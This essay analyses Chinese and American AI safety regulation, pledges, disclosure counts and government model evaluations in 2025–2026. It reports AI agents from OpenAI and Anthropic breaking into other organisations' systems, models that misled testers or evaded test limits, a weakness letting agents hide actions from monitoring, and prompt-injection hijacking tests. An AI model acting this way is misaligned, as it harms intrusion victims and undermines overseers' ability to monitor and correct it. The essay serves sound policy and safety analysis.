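Suspicion didn't prevent an agreement. Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China at Biden's National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that Beijing was at first unreceptive to the subject but came to see little downside in discussing it. In November 2024, in Peru, the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. By Gewirtz's account, the American side didn't want to talk about AI safety early in Trump's second term.

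American officials have similar suspicions. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and was in Geneva, doubts that China is as uninterested in AGI, or as ignorant of its risks, as it claims. He thinks China has fallen behind because it lacks computing power, not because it chose another path.

### Amodei's proposal and its Chinese critics

Several Americans called for slower AI development in June and July 2026, among them Sam Altman, executives at Anthropic and more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) reports that Chinese media covered some of this but the government said nothing. In September, Amodei published an essay that called for a slowdown, but also for tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation to preserve the American lead over the Chinese Communist Party.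 The Foreign Ministry and state media responded within days.

Sheehan and Zhuang found that the official criticism was overwhelmingly about how Amodei and others talk about China, and little of it was about slowing down. They argue that if someone combines a technology proposal with an attack on the party, the party will always respond to the attack. The silence in the summer fits this explanation. But officials also had other reasons to respond to Amodei's essay, which was bigger news and came shortly before a summit between Trump and Xi.

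State newspapers were the harshest critics. The nationalist Global Times called the essay a Cold War script whose real purpose was to contain China and shut it out of global AI governance. China Daily, which is aimed at foreign readers, called the support from Altman and Musk a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. It compared the three companies to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list. Both newspapers also accused American companies of smearing China to justify export controls, enormous spending and rules that would keep out competitors.

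In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a Global Times report, Chinese experts say that Americans who want to slow AI development and Americans who refuse to are both trying to contain China. No American decision about the pace of AI could disprove this, so the belief is as resistant to evidence as the American belief that Chinese safety talk is propaganda.

The Foreign Ministry softened its tone within a day. On 14 September its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". On 15 September he said the speed of AI development made it more important to strengthen safeguards promptly and stop the technology from getting out of control, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). He added that no country or company could find effective solutions alone, and the United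 Nations should play the main role. The ministry seems to object more to American companies setting the terms than to caution.

Sheehan and Zhuang found more scepticism than rejection outside the government. Many people in China's technology and policy circles doubted Amodei's motives, and others doubted that a slowdown could work. But in conversation, some influential members of the AI policy community said they were increasingly concerned about the risks of frontier AI and interested in slowing down as one response. Sheehan and Zhuang don't name them, and people may be more open to the idea when talking to American researchers than when advising a minister.

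The belief that American safety talk is a tactic could weaken Chinese safeguards by discrediting these people, but there is little sign of that so far. On the same day that Guo complained of fearmongering, the CAC released a new version of its AI safety framework, which treats loss of control as a core risk. The framework is guidance, not law, and officials must have started drafting it long before Amodei published his essay. But if they had decided that loss of control was an American pretext, they would hardly have made it so prominent. So far, the suspicion has more visibly damaged cooperation, as in Geneva, than China's own rules.

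### Chinese arguments against racing

Some of the clearest arguments that racing undermines safety come from China. In *Beyond the AI Race*, the Tsinghua University scholar Xiao argues that when countries treat AI as a competition to win, they prioritize speed and disclose less. Sharing information becomes politically sensitive, and they cooperate less on risks. Policymakers also start to interpret the other side's precautions as strategic moves, which deepens mistrust. The reception of Amodei's essay is an example, although his request for tighter chip controls made the essay easy to see as strategic.

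Xiao also warns that an AI system may malfunction in a way that looks like an attack. If a faulty AI agent caused a Chinese power company's network to fail, officials who thought the United States hostile might suspect sabotage, and they might have very little time to find out whether they were right. A country's beliefs about its rival could then turn an accident into a crisis, even if both countries had tested their systems carefully.

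Xiao doesn't think a grand bargain is realistic and suggests smaller steps, such as exchanges on how to test models, exercises in which both sides respond to an imagined failure, and a channel for communicating about real incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has listed such a channel among the aims of the new US-China dialogue, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang has made a similar argument. He told the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025 that disorderly competition between countries over AI would be a "grey rhino", an obvious danger that people neglect. He also said that a driver can't accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work. Ding outranks the editors of the Global Times, so his warning is better evidence of the official position than the newspaper is.

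It's less clear how much such warnings reveal about what China will do. A country that is behind has an interest in persuading the leader not to race. According to a translation by Cowhig (2026), Chen's article also describes AI as the main arena of global technological competition and calls for innovation as the driving force, with security as the baseline. Ding's remark about brakes is compatible with that, since good brakes in his comparison are meant to let the driver go faster.

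### Do Chinese rules loosen when China falls behind?

Singer and Sheehan offer the best-known account of why Chinese AI rules become stricter or looser. China's leaders ease controls when they think the country is technologically weak, because they then see technology as a source of growth, and reassert control when they think it is strong. The economy also matters, because strict rules are easier to bear when growth is high.

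According to Singer and Sheehan, China was trying to catch up with the United States from 2017 to early 2020 and regulated AI very little. By 2020 Chinese companies dominated facial recognition, and many in the Communist Party thought China had largely drawn level. The economy grew by 8.4 per cent in 2021. The government felt able to fine Alibaba $2.8 billion, stop the stock-market listing of its affiliate Ant Group and write strict rules for recommendation algorithms.

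OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a month after the American chip controls, and China's leaders discovered that they were behind. Growth had also fallen to one of its lowest rates in decades. The CAC still published a strict draft regulation in April 2023, which would have required developers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all their training data and outputs. Chinese scholars published objections, and Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly. The final version that July was much softer, and the government put off a general AI law. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan titled an analysis of the change "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security".

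The CAC's decision to soften its draft provisions is probably the best Chinese example of American competition leading to a weaker rule. But the pressure came from ChatGPT's quality, the chip controls and a weak economy, and didn't depend on anyone thinking OpenAI was careless. The provisions were also only a draft and dealt with what chatbots learn and say, so relaxing them probably did little to increase the risk of a cyberattack or of losing control of a model.

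Even in 2023, when its leaders had most reason to feel behind, China kept products off the market until it was ready to regulate them. According to CNA, Chinese companies delayed chatbot launches for months while the CAC finished its rules, and released several major products after the rules took effect in August.

Some of the later easing may have had nothing to do with the United States. The CAC registered 238 generative AI services in 2024, up from 64 in 2023. Singer and Sheehan suggest that regulators had become more confident they could control what chatbots say, and may also have decided that the danger was smaller than they had thought. A chatbot's slip about Tiananmen reaches one user, whereas a social media post can reach millions, so relaxing the rules because the risk was smaller would not be corner-cutting.

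In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 restored the leadership's confidence, and controls began to tighten again, as one would expect from the account. In March, the government adopted rules on labelling AI-generated content. Officials in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, reportedly began screening the company's potential investors, and some of its staff reportedly had to hand in their passports.

The idea that feeling behind leads to looser rules fits 2026 less well. After Mythos appeared, many Chinese technologists were impressed "to the point of despair", Remler told the Los Angeles Times, and the economy was still under strain. Yet Beijing finalised rules on human-like chatbots in April, issued a policy on AI agents in May, and has started drafting a compulsory safety standard for agents.

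China's leaders may not share the technologists' despair. Singer and Sheehan also warned in 2025 that technological confidence and economic growth were now pulling policy in opposite directions, which made it harder to predict. The warning was fair, but it means almost any policy since then would be consistent with their account.

Sheehan has since described a different pattern, which may fit 2026 better. He told ChinaTalk that the party first makes sure a new technology doesn't threaten its control of speech, then spreads the technology through the economy, and finally deals with the social harm. It did this with the internet. With AI, the first stage ran from 2021 to 2023, the AI+ Initiative is part of the second, and the 2026 rules on human-like chatbots are an early sign of the third. If this is right, Chinese rules are getting stricter mainly because AI is spreading in China, and beliefs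 about the United States have little to do with it.

### Being behind

A country that is behind can have a reason to cut corners even if it thinks its rival is careful. Suppose that A in the invented race has fallen behind and wins only 30 per cent of the time, instead of 50, when both are careful. Cutting corners still raises its chance of winning by 20 percentage points, and nothing else changes. Even if A knows that B is careful, it does very slightly better by cutting corners, because it can then expect 42 rather than 41.8.

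Even if B, the leader, knew that A was being careless, it would do slightly better by being careful (42 against 41.8), so A's carelessness wouldn't make B careless. With other numbers it might, and a country much further behind might see no point in gambling, as Stafford and colleagues found in their model. But evidence that B tests its models thoroughly would not make A more careful. A would become more careful only if it caught up or B slowed down.

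Being behind can also make the danger seem distant. Chan (2026) explains in the New York Times essay *China is scared of AI* that Chinese companies are working on self-improving AI, as American companies are. But they have less computing power and are progressing more slowly, so they think the point at which such systems could escape control is a long way off. Chinese policymakers seem to agree. People who believe this may do little about loss of control even if they feel no pressure to race. They could be wrong about how far off that point is, or distillation or a new technique could bring it closer.

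### What Chinese developers say

Chinese developers talk about chips much more than about American safety. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that his company's problem was the bans on advanced chips and had never been money. Remler says that leaders of top Chinese laboratories have been open about how little computing power they have at the frontier, and that some think they may never catch up.

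Chan writes that Chinese companies are, if anything, trying to speed up to narrow the gap with American models. But it is hard to find public statements by Chinese developers that they would shorten their tests because OpenAI or Anthropic had done so, or that they have held back a finished model because it seemed dangerous.

Chinese developers also compete with one another. DeepSeek's price cuts in May 2024 set off a price war with Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance, which Liang said he hadn't intended. A company that has to release a new model soon after a Chinese competitor does would have a reason to hurry even if every American laboratory closed. Chinese developers also have much less money than their American rivals. Sheehan told the Los Angeles Times that OpenAI was worth nearly $800 billion, compared with about $20 billion for each of the leading publicly traded Chinese companies. An extra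 month of testing takes up a larger share of a small company's staff and chips.

The Chinese government sometimes slows these companies down. According to Gewirtz, the companies want to buy Nvidia's chips, but regulators have stopped them for fear of giving the United States leverage. If catching up mattered most to Beijing, it would let the companies buy as many chips as they could get.

Sheehan says that Chinese laboratories' tests for frontier risks are "nowhere near" the level of American ones. He blames the Chinese government's rules rather than the AI race. Chinese companies already have so many obligations to regulators, he told ChinaTalk, that they don't add voluntary tests. American laboratories, which have few legal duties, have put more effort into voluntary testing.

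## Safety rules, standards and testing in China

Sheehan thinks that companies' obligations in China crowd out voluntary testing. Those obligations are mostly about the content AI systems produce for the public. Chinese officials have also written a good deal about dangerous abilities and loss of control, but nearly all of it is guidance that companies don't have to follow.

### What companies must do

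The main regulation is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which has been in force since August 2023 and covers services open to the public. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must register the model with regulators and pass a security assessment before launch. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), the provider must show that the model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination, deals fairly in business, respects people's rights and is adequately transparent and reliable.

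A national standard from April 2025 turns these aims into tests. It covers 31 kinds of risk in five areas: content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability. Providers check their training data, test the model against numerical thresholds before release, and monitor it afterwards. The standard is officially only "recommended", but companies that must pass a compulsory assessment have little reason to invent their own criteria instead of using it.

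None of the five areas deals directly with helping someone build a weapon, or with a system escaping human control. The numerical thresholds measure how a chatbot behaves, for example when a user raises a forbidden subject. A dangerous-capability test measures what the model could do for someone who had got past its refusals, and a very well-behaved model could still do badly on it. The thresholds therefore seem to be weak evidence for Zhang and colleagues' claim that regulators are willing to set safety standards based on capability. Their argument that regulators could extend the existing process to more severe dangers is more convincing, because China already makes companies pass an assessment before launch, and officials could add a test to it.

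The assessment also comes late, because the Interim Measures don't apply to a model that a company uses only in its own research, however powerful it is. Newer rules on ethics reviews apply earlier. China's industry ministry and nine other institutions issued them on 2 April 2026, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) by Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety. Companies, universities and research institutes must set up committees that review AI projects before they begin, and certain high-risk projects need a second review by experts. An earlier draft asked for committees only "where conditions permit", but the final version dropped that phrase. How much the reviews will restrain a frontier laboratory depends on technical standards that two government-linked institutes still have to write.

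Most of the other binding rules deal with products. Companies have to label AI-generated content, for example. On 10 April 2026 the CAC and four other agencies issued final rules on companion chatbots, which took effect on 15 July. The draft had covered all humanlike AI, but the final rules cover only services that offer "continuous emotional interaction". The draft would also have required a person to take over the conversation in an emergency, such as a user talking about suicide. The final rules instead call for the provider to intervene with help and to contact a guardian or emergency contact. The rules for children became stricter, banning virtual partners and virtual relatives for minors and requiring parental consent for users under 14. These obligations are serious, but they don't limit how good a model can be at hacking.

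The May 2026 policy on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, comes closer to addressing the dangers people fear from frontier AI. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, it tells developers to improve how they detect, interrupt and reverse improper behaviour by agents, and names "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Under the policy, users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

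It is harder to say how binding the policy is. City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* describes compulsory standards, government registration and product recalls for agents in high-risk sectors such as healthcare and public safety, while low-risk sectors regulate themselves. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) calls the same document "implementation guidelines", which seems more accurate because officials still have to write the standards.

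The tiers also depend on an agent's sector. An agent that writes software for an online shop might count as low-risk even if the model behind it could hack into a power company. The policy also sets a target of 70 per cent adoption in major industries by 2027, which gives officials a reason not to make the standards too demanding.

China has no general AI law. Three groups of legal scholars have drafted one, and one group now wants developers to monitor and prevent catastrophes that a loss of control might cause. But in April 2026 two articles in state media argued that such a law would be premature or too rigid. In August a senior Foreign Ministry official told a UN meeting that China was speeding up research into broader legislation. Last year's amendment to the Cybersecurity Law mentions AI risk monitoring, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* points out that the amendment describes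 what the state will do and gives developers no new duties.

### Reporting incidents

A 2025 Chinese regulation requires companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian think tank ASPI, asks whether outsiders would hear about it if a Chinese laboratory's agents did what OpenAI's did to Hugging Face. The public first heard about that incident from the victim, Hugging Face. A Chinese victim would report to the authorities and might never say anything publicly. American federal law doesn't guarantee public disclosure either, as Colville notes, but American victims and companies are freer to speak.

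He gives an example of how companies can come to disclose less. Z.ai built a public list of software flaws that its model GLM-5.3 had found, and said the list included only flaws that were already public. The list later disappeared from the company's website, where Z.ai now says it will publish future findings through state databases. Caution is sensible because a list of unrepaired flaws is useful to attackers, but the change leaves outsiders dependent on what the government chooses to release.

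Chinese developers' technical papers are one of the few other sources, and several report that models tried to get around the limits of a test or training exercise. None reports that a model caused a security incident in anyone else's systems, and Colville knows of no outside evaluator who has produced evidence of one. This lack of reports is only weak evidence that no such incident has happened, because under the present rules outsiders would probably not hear about one.

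### Loss of control in the official guidance

TC260 has published a version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024, under the guidance of the CAC. Each version lists risks and pairs them with remedies. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes these updates as a way for the CAC to keep its influence over AI without rushing out new binding laws.

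In version 1.0, TC260 treated loss of control as a future risk, writing that one could not rule out an AI that acquired resources on its own, copied itself, became self-aware and competed with humans for control. In version 2.0, a year later, it added that this might follow a sudden leap in intelligence and made preventing loss of control part of one of its governing principles.

Version 2.0 also contained more remedies. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, highlight several, including "circuit breakers" and one-click controls for extreme situations, and human control systems at critical stages. TC260 also wanted developers to keep sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of their training data. To address the risks of open-weight models, it proposed only that developers look harder for flaws that spread from one model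 to others built on it.

By September 2026, TC260 was citing industry reports of existing models that had disobeyed their users or misled the people testing them (*AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, 2026). The framework's preface says that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself, and that people need to watch whether the speed and direction of progress will outrun their ability to foresee and control it. The framework also calls for research into shared rules on catastrophic risks.

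In the new version, TC260 acknowledges the risks of China's own strategy of releasing open-weight models. Users can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't fix every copy. TC260 also criticises closed models, because their developers design the safeguards alone and outsiders find them hard to audit.

TC260 still calls innovation the first priority. It also lists export controls by "individual countries" among the security risks to AI, because they can cut off supplies of chips and software. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a single document can cover both loss of control over AI and American trade policy. The passage on export controls could support the view that Chinese safety talk is a tactic, while almost everything on loss of control could support the view that it is sincere.

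Companies don't have to follow the framework. SemiAnalysis, a research firm in California, found that version 3.0 imposes no mandatory duties linked to what a model can do, according to The Indian Express. If a developer's model became much better at designing pathogens, the framework would not require the developer to test for that, tell anyone or delay a release.

The framework is guidance, but Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn it into binding standards and rules much faster than the United States would with similar guidance. Four months after version 1.0 of the framework came out, TC260 published a draft plan of the technical standards needed to implement it. By October 2025, some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in effect. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading AI risks.

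But labelling is a poor guide to how soon China will treat loss of control the same way. The party wanted to control online content long before chatbots existed, and companies know how to add a label. Sheehan and Singer say that testing for frontier risks is immature everywhere. An official who wanted to make such tests compulsory would first have to decide which ones are good enough.

TC260 set up a dedicated AI safety working group on 20 March 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Its chair is Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory. At the first meeting he called for anticipating frontier risks and for countries to recognise one another's test results. Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026) reports that more than 350 people from over 200 organisations attended the group's second plenary meeting of the year in May and discussed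 16 proposed national standards.

Chinese standards work is further along on agents than on most subjects. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, became very popular in China early in 2026, and several agencies warned about flaws in it and attacks on it. The Ministry of State Security published a guide to using it, the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual". TC260 then published a 90-page report that identifies 11 threats from agents and proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next year or two. The push for agent standards therefore came largely from concern about software that Chinese people were installing on their own computers, and had little to do with how careful American laboratories were.

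In July, officials released seven documents on how agents identify themselves, connect to one another and call outside services. These are recommendations, although the Russian technology site iXBT covered them as a national standard. The compulsory agent-safety standard is still being drafted, and no final version seems to have appeared by mid-November. Until one does, companies that make agents have plenty of official advice on loss of control but very few specific obligations.

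### Company pledges

In December 2024, 17 Chinese AI companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek, signed a set of safety commitments drawn up by a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to assess models before releasing them and to keep testing them afterwards. The tests were to include red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weak points.

The text closely follows one that developers from several countries signed at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, was among the original signatories. The signatories promised to publish a framework setting out which risks they would consider intolerable and what they would do as a model approached them. In 2025, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled their commitments. Compliance among signatories outside China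 was uneven.

The Chinese pledge was revised and reissued at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Signatories of the new text agree to do more to assess how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields", which may refer to weapons. Five companies signed for the first time. DeepSeek, then the best-known Chinese developer, had signed the first version but did not sign this one. The reason isn't public, and the missing signature doesn't show that DeepSeek had withdrawn its earlier promise or stopped testing.

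More pledges followed as interest moved to agents. Thirteen companies signed one on agent safety in February 2026. On 4 November, 20 organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi, launched another, led by CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists its eight measures, which include stronger defences against attack and better internal oversight, but also faster deployment of agents in manufacturing and commerce.

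In July 2025, Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed non-profit, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, the nearest Chinese equivalent to the safety frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic. It sets two kinds of threshold for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. As a model approaches a "yellow line", its developer should add protections and oversight before going further. If the model crosses a "red line", the developer may have to restrict further development or keep the model from the public. A model crosses one of the red lines if it makes harmful biological agents easier to obtain and spread.

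The two organisations want developers to predict a model's abilities before building it, test it before release and monitor it afterwards. They also tested Chinese and foreign models, using software from Britain's AI Security Institute, and published the results. Their framework is much more specific than the company pledges, but they wrote it as an example for developers to adopt, so DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba are not obliged to follow it.

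### The China AI Safety and Development Association

The July 2025 pledge came out under the name of the China AI Safety and Development Association, which began in February 2025 at an event alongside the Paris AI summit. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, and the computer scientist Andrew Yao. The association is easy to mistake for a Chinese version of CAISI or Britain's AI Security Institute, and its representatives have encouraged the comparison.

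Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that China's AI safety institute mainly represents the country in international discussions and also advises the government. It doesn't test frontier models itself and has no role in regulating them. In Chinese it is called a network, and its members do their own work. Three of them, CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, evaluate AI systems. Later in 2025, AI Frontiers reported that the institute had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website.

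An organisation like this could still be useful, because it gives foreign governments someone to talk to and scientists who worry about catastrophic risks a more official platform. At its first plenary on safety in Shanghai, the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned that people might misuse AI to make weapons of mass destruction, according to Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap*. But Singer and colleagues suspect that the government supports the association mostly to gain a part in global discussions. A company that ignored the association's advice would face no consequences from it.

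### Counting published tests

Rules and pledges don't show what companies do. Counting how often companies publish safety test results is one way to find out, but two recent counts give very different impressions.

SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. Only 31 (3.6 per cent) had a published safety result that could be matched to the specific model, and only nine (1.1 per cent) had one by launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 of the models. It counted many kinds of tests, from toxic language and privacy to dangerous capabilities, but not a company's general statement that it had tested a model for safety.

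Concordia AI found that five of ten leading developers had reported safety results with at least one release in a one-year period. A developer counted even if it released other models without results. SemiAnalysis counted each model separately and went back to 2021, when few developers anywhere published such results.

Both counts can be right. Suppose ten developers each release 20 models in a year, and five of them publish safety results for one model each. Half the developers have then published results, but for only 5 of the 200 models, or 2.5 per cent. Concordia AI's figure is better evidence of how many companies have begun to publish safety tests, while SemiAnalysis's is better for judging how likely someone is to find results for a particular Chinese model.

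The delay in publishing results matters more in China than elsewhere because so many Chinese models are open-weight. In 22 of SemiAnalysis's 31 cases, the results came out after the model did. If they revealed a serious problem with an open-weight model, people could already have downloaded the model.

SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published dangerous-capability tests covering cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. This is probably its most important finding, since small or specialised models may need few such tests. But it gave no comparable count for American companies, so its percentages can't show how much less Chinese developers disclose than American ones.

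The counts also leave out what companies test in private. Every public chatbot that falls under the Interim Measures has to pass a security assessment, so many of the 813 releases with no disclosure probably went through some testing, mostly on content. According to Zhang and colleagues, DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can replicate themselves or help with cyberattacks but hasn't published the results, which would make a company look careless in either count.

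Government-linked testers also withhold many of their results. In 2025 CAICT tested 15 coding models from DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and Z.ai, and rated two as high-risk. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* notes that the November report on these tests was the first in which CAICT published its coding-model results in full. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT found serious risks in Chinese models but anonymized most of the results it published. Chinese officials can therefore know which models did badly when foreign governments and ordinary users don't.

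CAICT expanded its tests in February 2026 to include deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. The tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of these topics, and it was unclear when the rest would follow.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, found large differences between Chinese companies. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) rates Z.ai as more transparent than its Chinese peers, with some safety research built into its products, and gives DeepSeek a failing grade. Indexes like this reward disclosure, so any private testing would have done little to raise DeepSeek's grade.

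### What outside testers found

Outsiders can run their own tests on open-weight models, whatever the developer has published. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models, and CAISI's duties include assessing the abilities of "adversary AI systems". Some of this work measures who is ahead. CAISI's evaluations of Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro concentrate on skills such as mathematics and software engineering, which are little evidence of how careful the developers were.

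CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July, is more informative about safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking. But when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved developing ways to exploit software flaws, without stating a malicious purpose, it never refused. It also answered more sensitive questions about biology than the American models did, and in more detail, though it answered fewer than other Chinese models. (CAISI measured willingness and detail, not whether the answers were correct.)

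Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did better in CAISI's tests of hijacking, in which someone hides instructions in an email or document so that an agent works for the attacker. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks, and none succeeded. Against a stronger, automated attack, the model lasted longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. Z.ai had published no results of its own on the model's safeguards or its resistance to hijacking.

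The comparison with American models is imperfect because CAISI tested them under different conditions. It ran a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2 on its own servers, so it didn't test any extra filters that Z.ai might apply to its online service. It tested the American models' safeguards with their filters on, as the public gets them. Someone who uses GLM-5.2 through Z.ai's website might therefore find it stricter than CAISI did. But anyone who downloads it avoids any such filters and can also remove the refusals trained into the model, so misuse could be easier than CAISI's results suggest.

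Moonshot's Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 at hacking but no better on safeguards. In the joint evaluation with Britain's AI Security Institute in summer 2026, CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on the browser vulnerabilities, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, and also completed a simulated attack on a network. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* cautions that this shows the model can finish such an attack under test conditions, not how reliably it could attack a real company. The testers also ran only some of their usual tests because of how they had to host the model.

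*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese study, rated some Chinese models more favorably. It tested 22 Chinese and American models on 94 kinds of risk and ranked 18 of them. Anthropic's Claude models came out safest, with the DeepSeek and GPT models level or close behind. Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama models were less consistent when testers tried to trick them. Most of the researchers work at institutes in Beijing, and the main institute does its research under the city government. The ranking doesn't look like propaganda, though, because it puts an American company first.

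These results don't flatly contradict CAISI's, because CAISI tested different models and looked closely at hacking and biology, while Tong and colleagues ranked models across risks from hate speech to self-replication. A model can do well overall and still give too much help with an attack. Almost all the models, American and Chinese, did worse on autonomy and catastrophic risks than on ordinary harmful content. Safety can also vary between one company's models. A version of DeepSeek's V3.2 optimised for long reasoning was more vulnerable than the standard version on several measures.

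Concordia AI runs a monitor that tracks such risks and publishes the findings in *AI Safety in China*. On 29 May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. On 12 August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. Part of that rise may come from changes in how the monitor measures risk, since Concordia AI launched a new version in July.

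### Releases held back

A developer can't take back a model's weights after publishing them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the cybersecurity risk. The model had found flaws in the Linux kernel and other widely used software. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August Z.ai offered to scan open-source projects for flaws and acknowledged that it could not control how people modified the model once the weights were public.

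Z.ai's delay is the clearest recent case of a Chinese developer slowing a release because of what a model could do. The framework doesn't impose duties based on a model's abilities, so the delay seems to have been Z.ai's own choice, though officials may have encouraged it in private. The step was limited, because a delay gives defenders time to repair their software but doesn't make the model safer once the weights are released. Z.ai also had commercial reasons to advertise how good its model was at finding flaws.

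On 29 October Concordia AI reported that Moonshot had curbed Kimi's help with offensive hacking. The British and American testers had already found Kimi K3's safeguards inadequate, but the timing alone doesn't show that their findings prompted the change. Anyone who had already downloaded an earlier version would still have it without the new limits.

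## Safety rules, practice and failures at American laboratories

American developers publish much more about safety than Chinese ones do, and most began doing so voluntarily. They have also had more publicly known failures. In 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems, and both companies then suspended some of their work.

### Tests and restricted releases

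Safety frameworks consist mainly of if-then rules. If a test shows that a model has a dangerous ability, the developer is supposed to wait until certain protections are ready. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) counted at least 12 companies with such frameworks by November 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier.

These rules can change what a company does. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each tested new models and could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. According to Bengio and colleagues, all three then added protections, including tighter security and real-time monitoring. They did so without proof that the models were dangerous, and while competing with one another.

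In early April 2026 Anthropic released Mythos only to a handful of trusted organisations because it was so good at finding flaws in software, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. In June it released Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, to the public. Within days the Commerce Department used export-control powers to order Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, according to the Future of Life Institute. NDTV instead describes the order as a ban on releasing Mythos to foreigners, and reports that it was issued no later than 12 June and ended on 30 June.

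Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77* that the US government asked OpenAI to limit the first version of its next model, GPT-5.6, to trusted partners while officials assessed what it could do. OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July.

Here worries about national security slowed two American companies, even though rivalry with other countries is supposed to make a government less patient. An official who fears what foreigners might do with a powerful model has a reason to delay its release, whether or not he thinks those foreigners are careless. The delay was short, though, and restricting who can use a model doesn't limit what its developer does with it internally.

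Outside evaluators can examine some of that internal work. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot earlier in 2026. They found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. OpenAI said it had repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the repairs when they published their findings on 22 October. OpenAI has since agreed to let at least some evaluators work inside the company, according to the commentator Zvi's *AI #197*. Amodei had called for such evaluators in September.

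xAI has a much weaker record of publishing its tests. It promised in its framework to share test results, then released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, a document much like a system card. An earlier draft of the framework had also set specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking, and when xAI published the final framework that August, the thresholds were gone. Another American company, Inflection AI, promised a framework at the Seoul summit in 2024 and had still not published one when researchers checked the following year.

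### Twelve frameworks, 65 criteria

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They adapted the criteria from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company gets 0 per cent on a criterion if its framework doesn't mention the subject and 100 per cent if it meets the highest standard. The criteria fall into four groups that count equally towards the total.

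| Company | Overall | Governance | Treating risks | Analysing risks | Identifying risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 (UAE) | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
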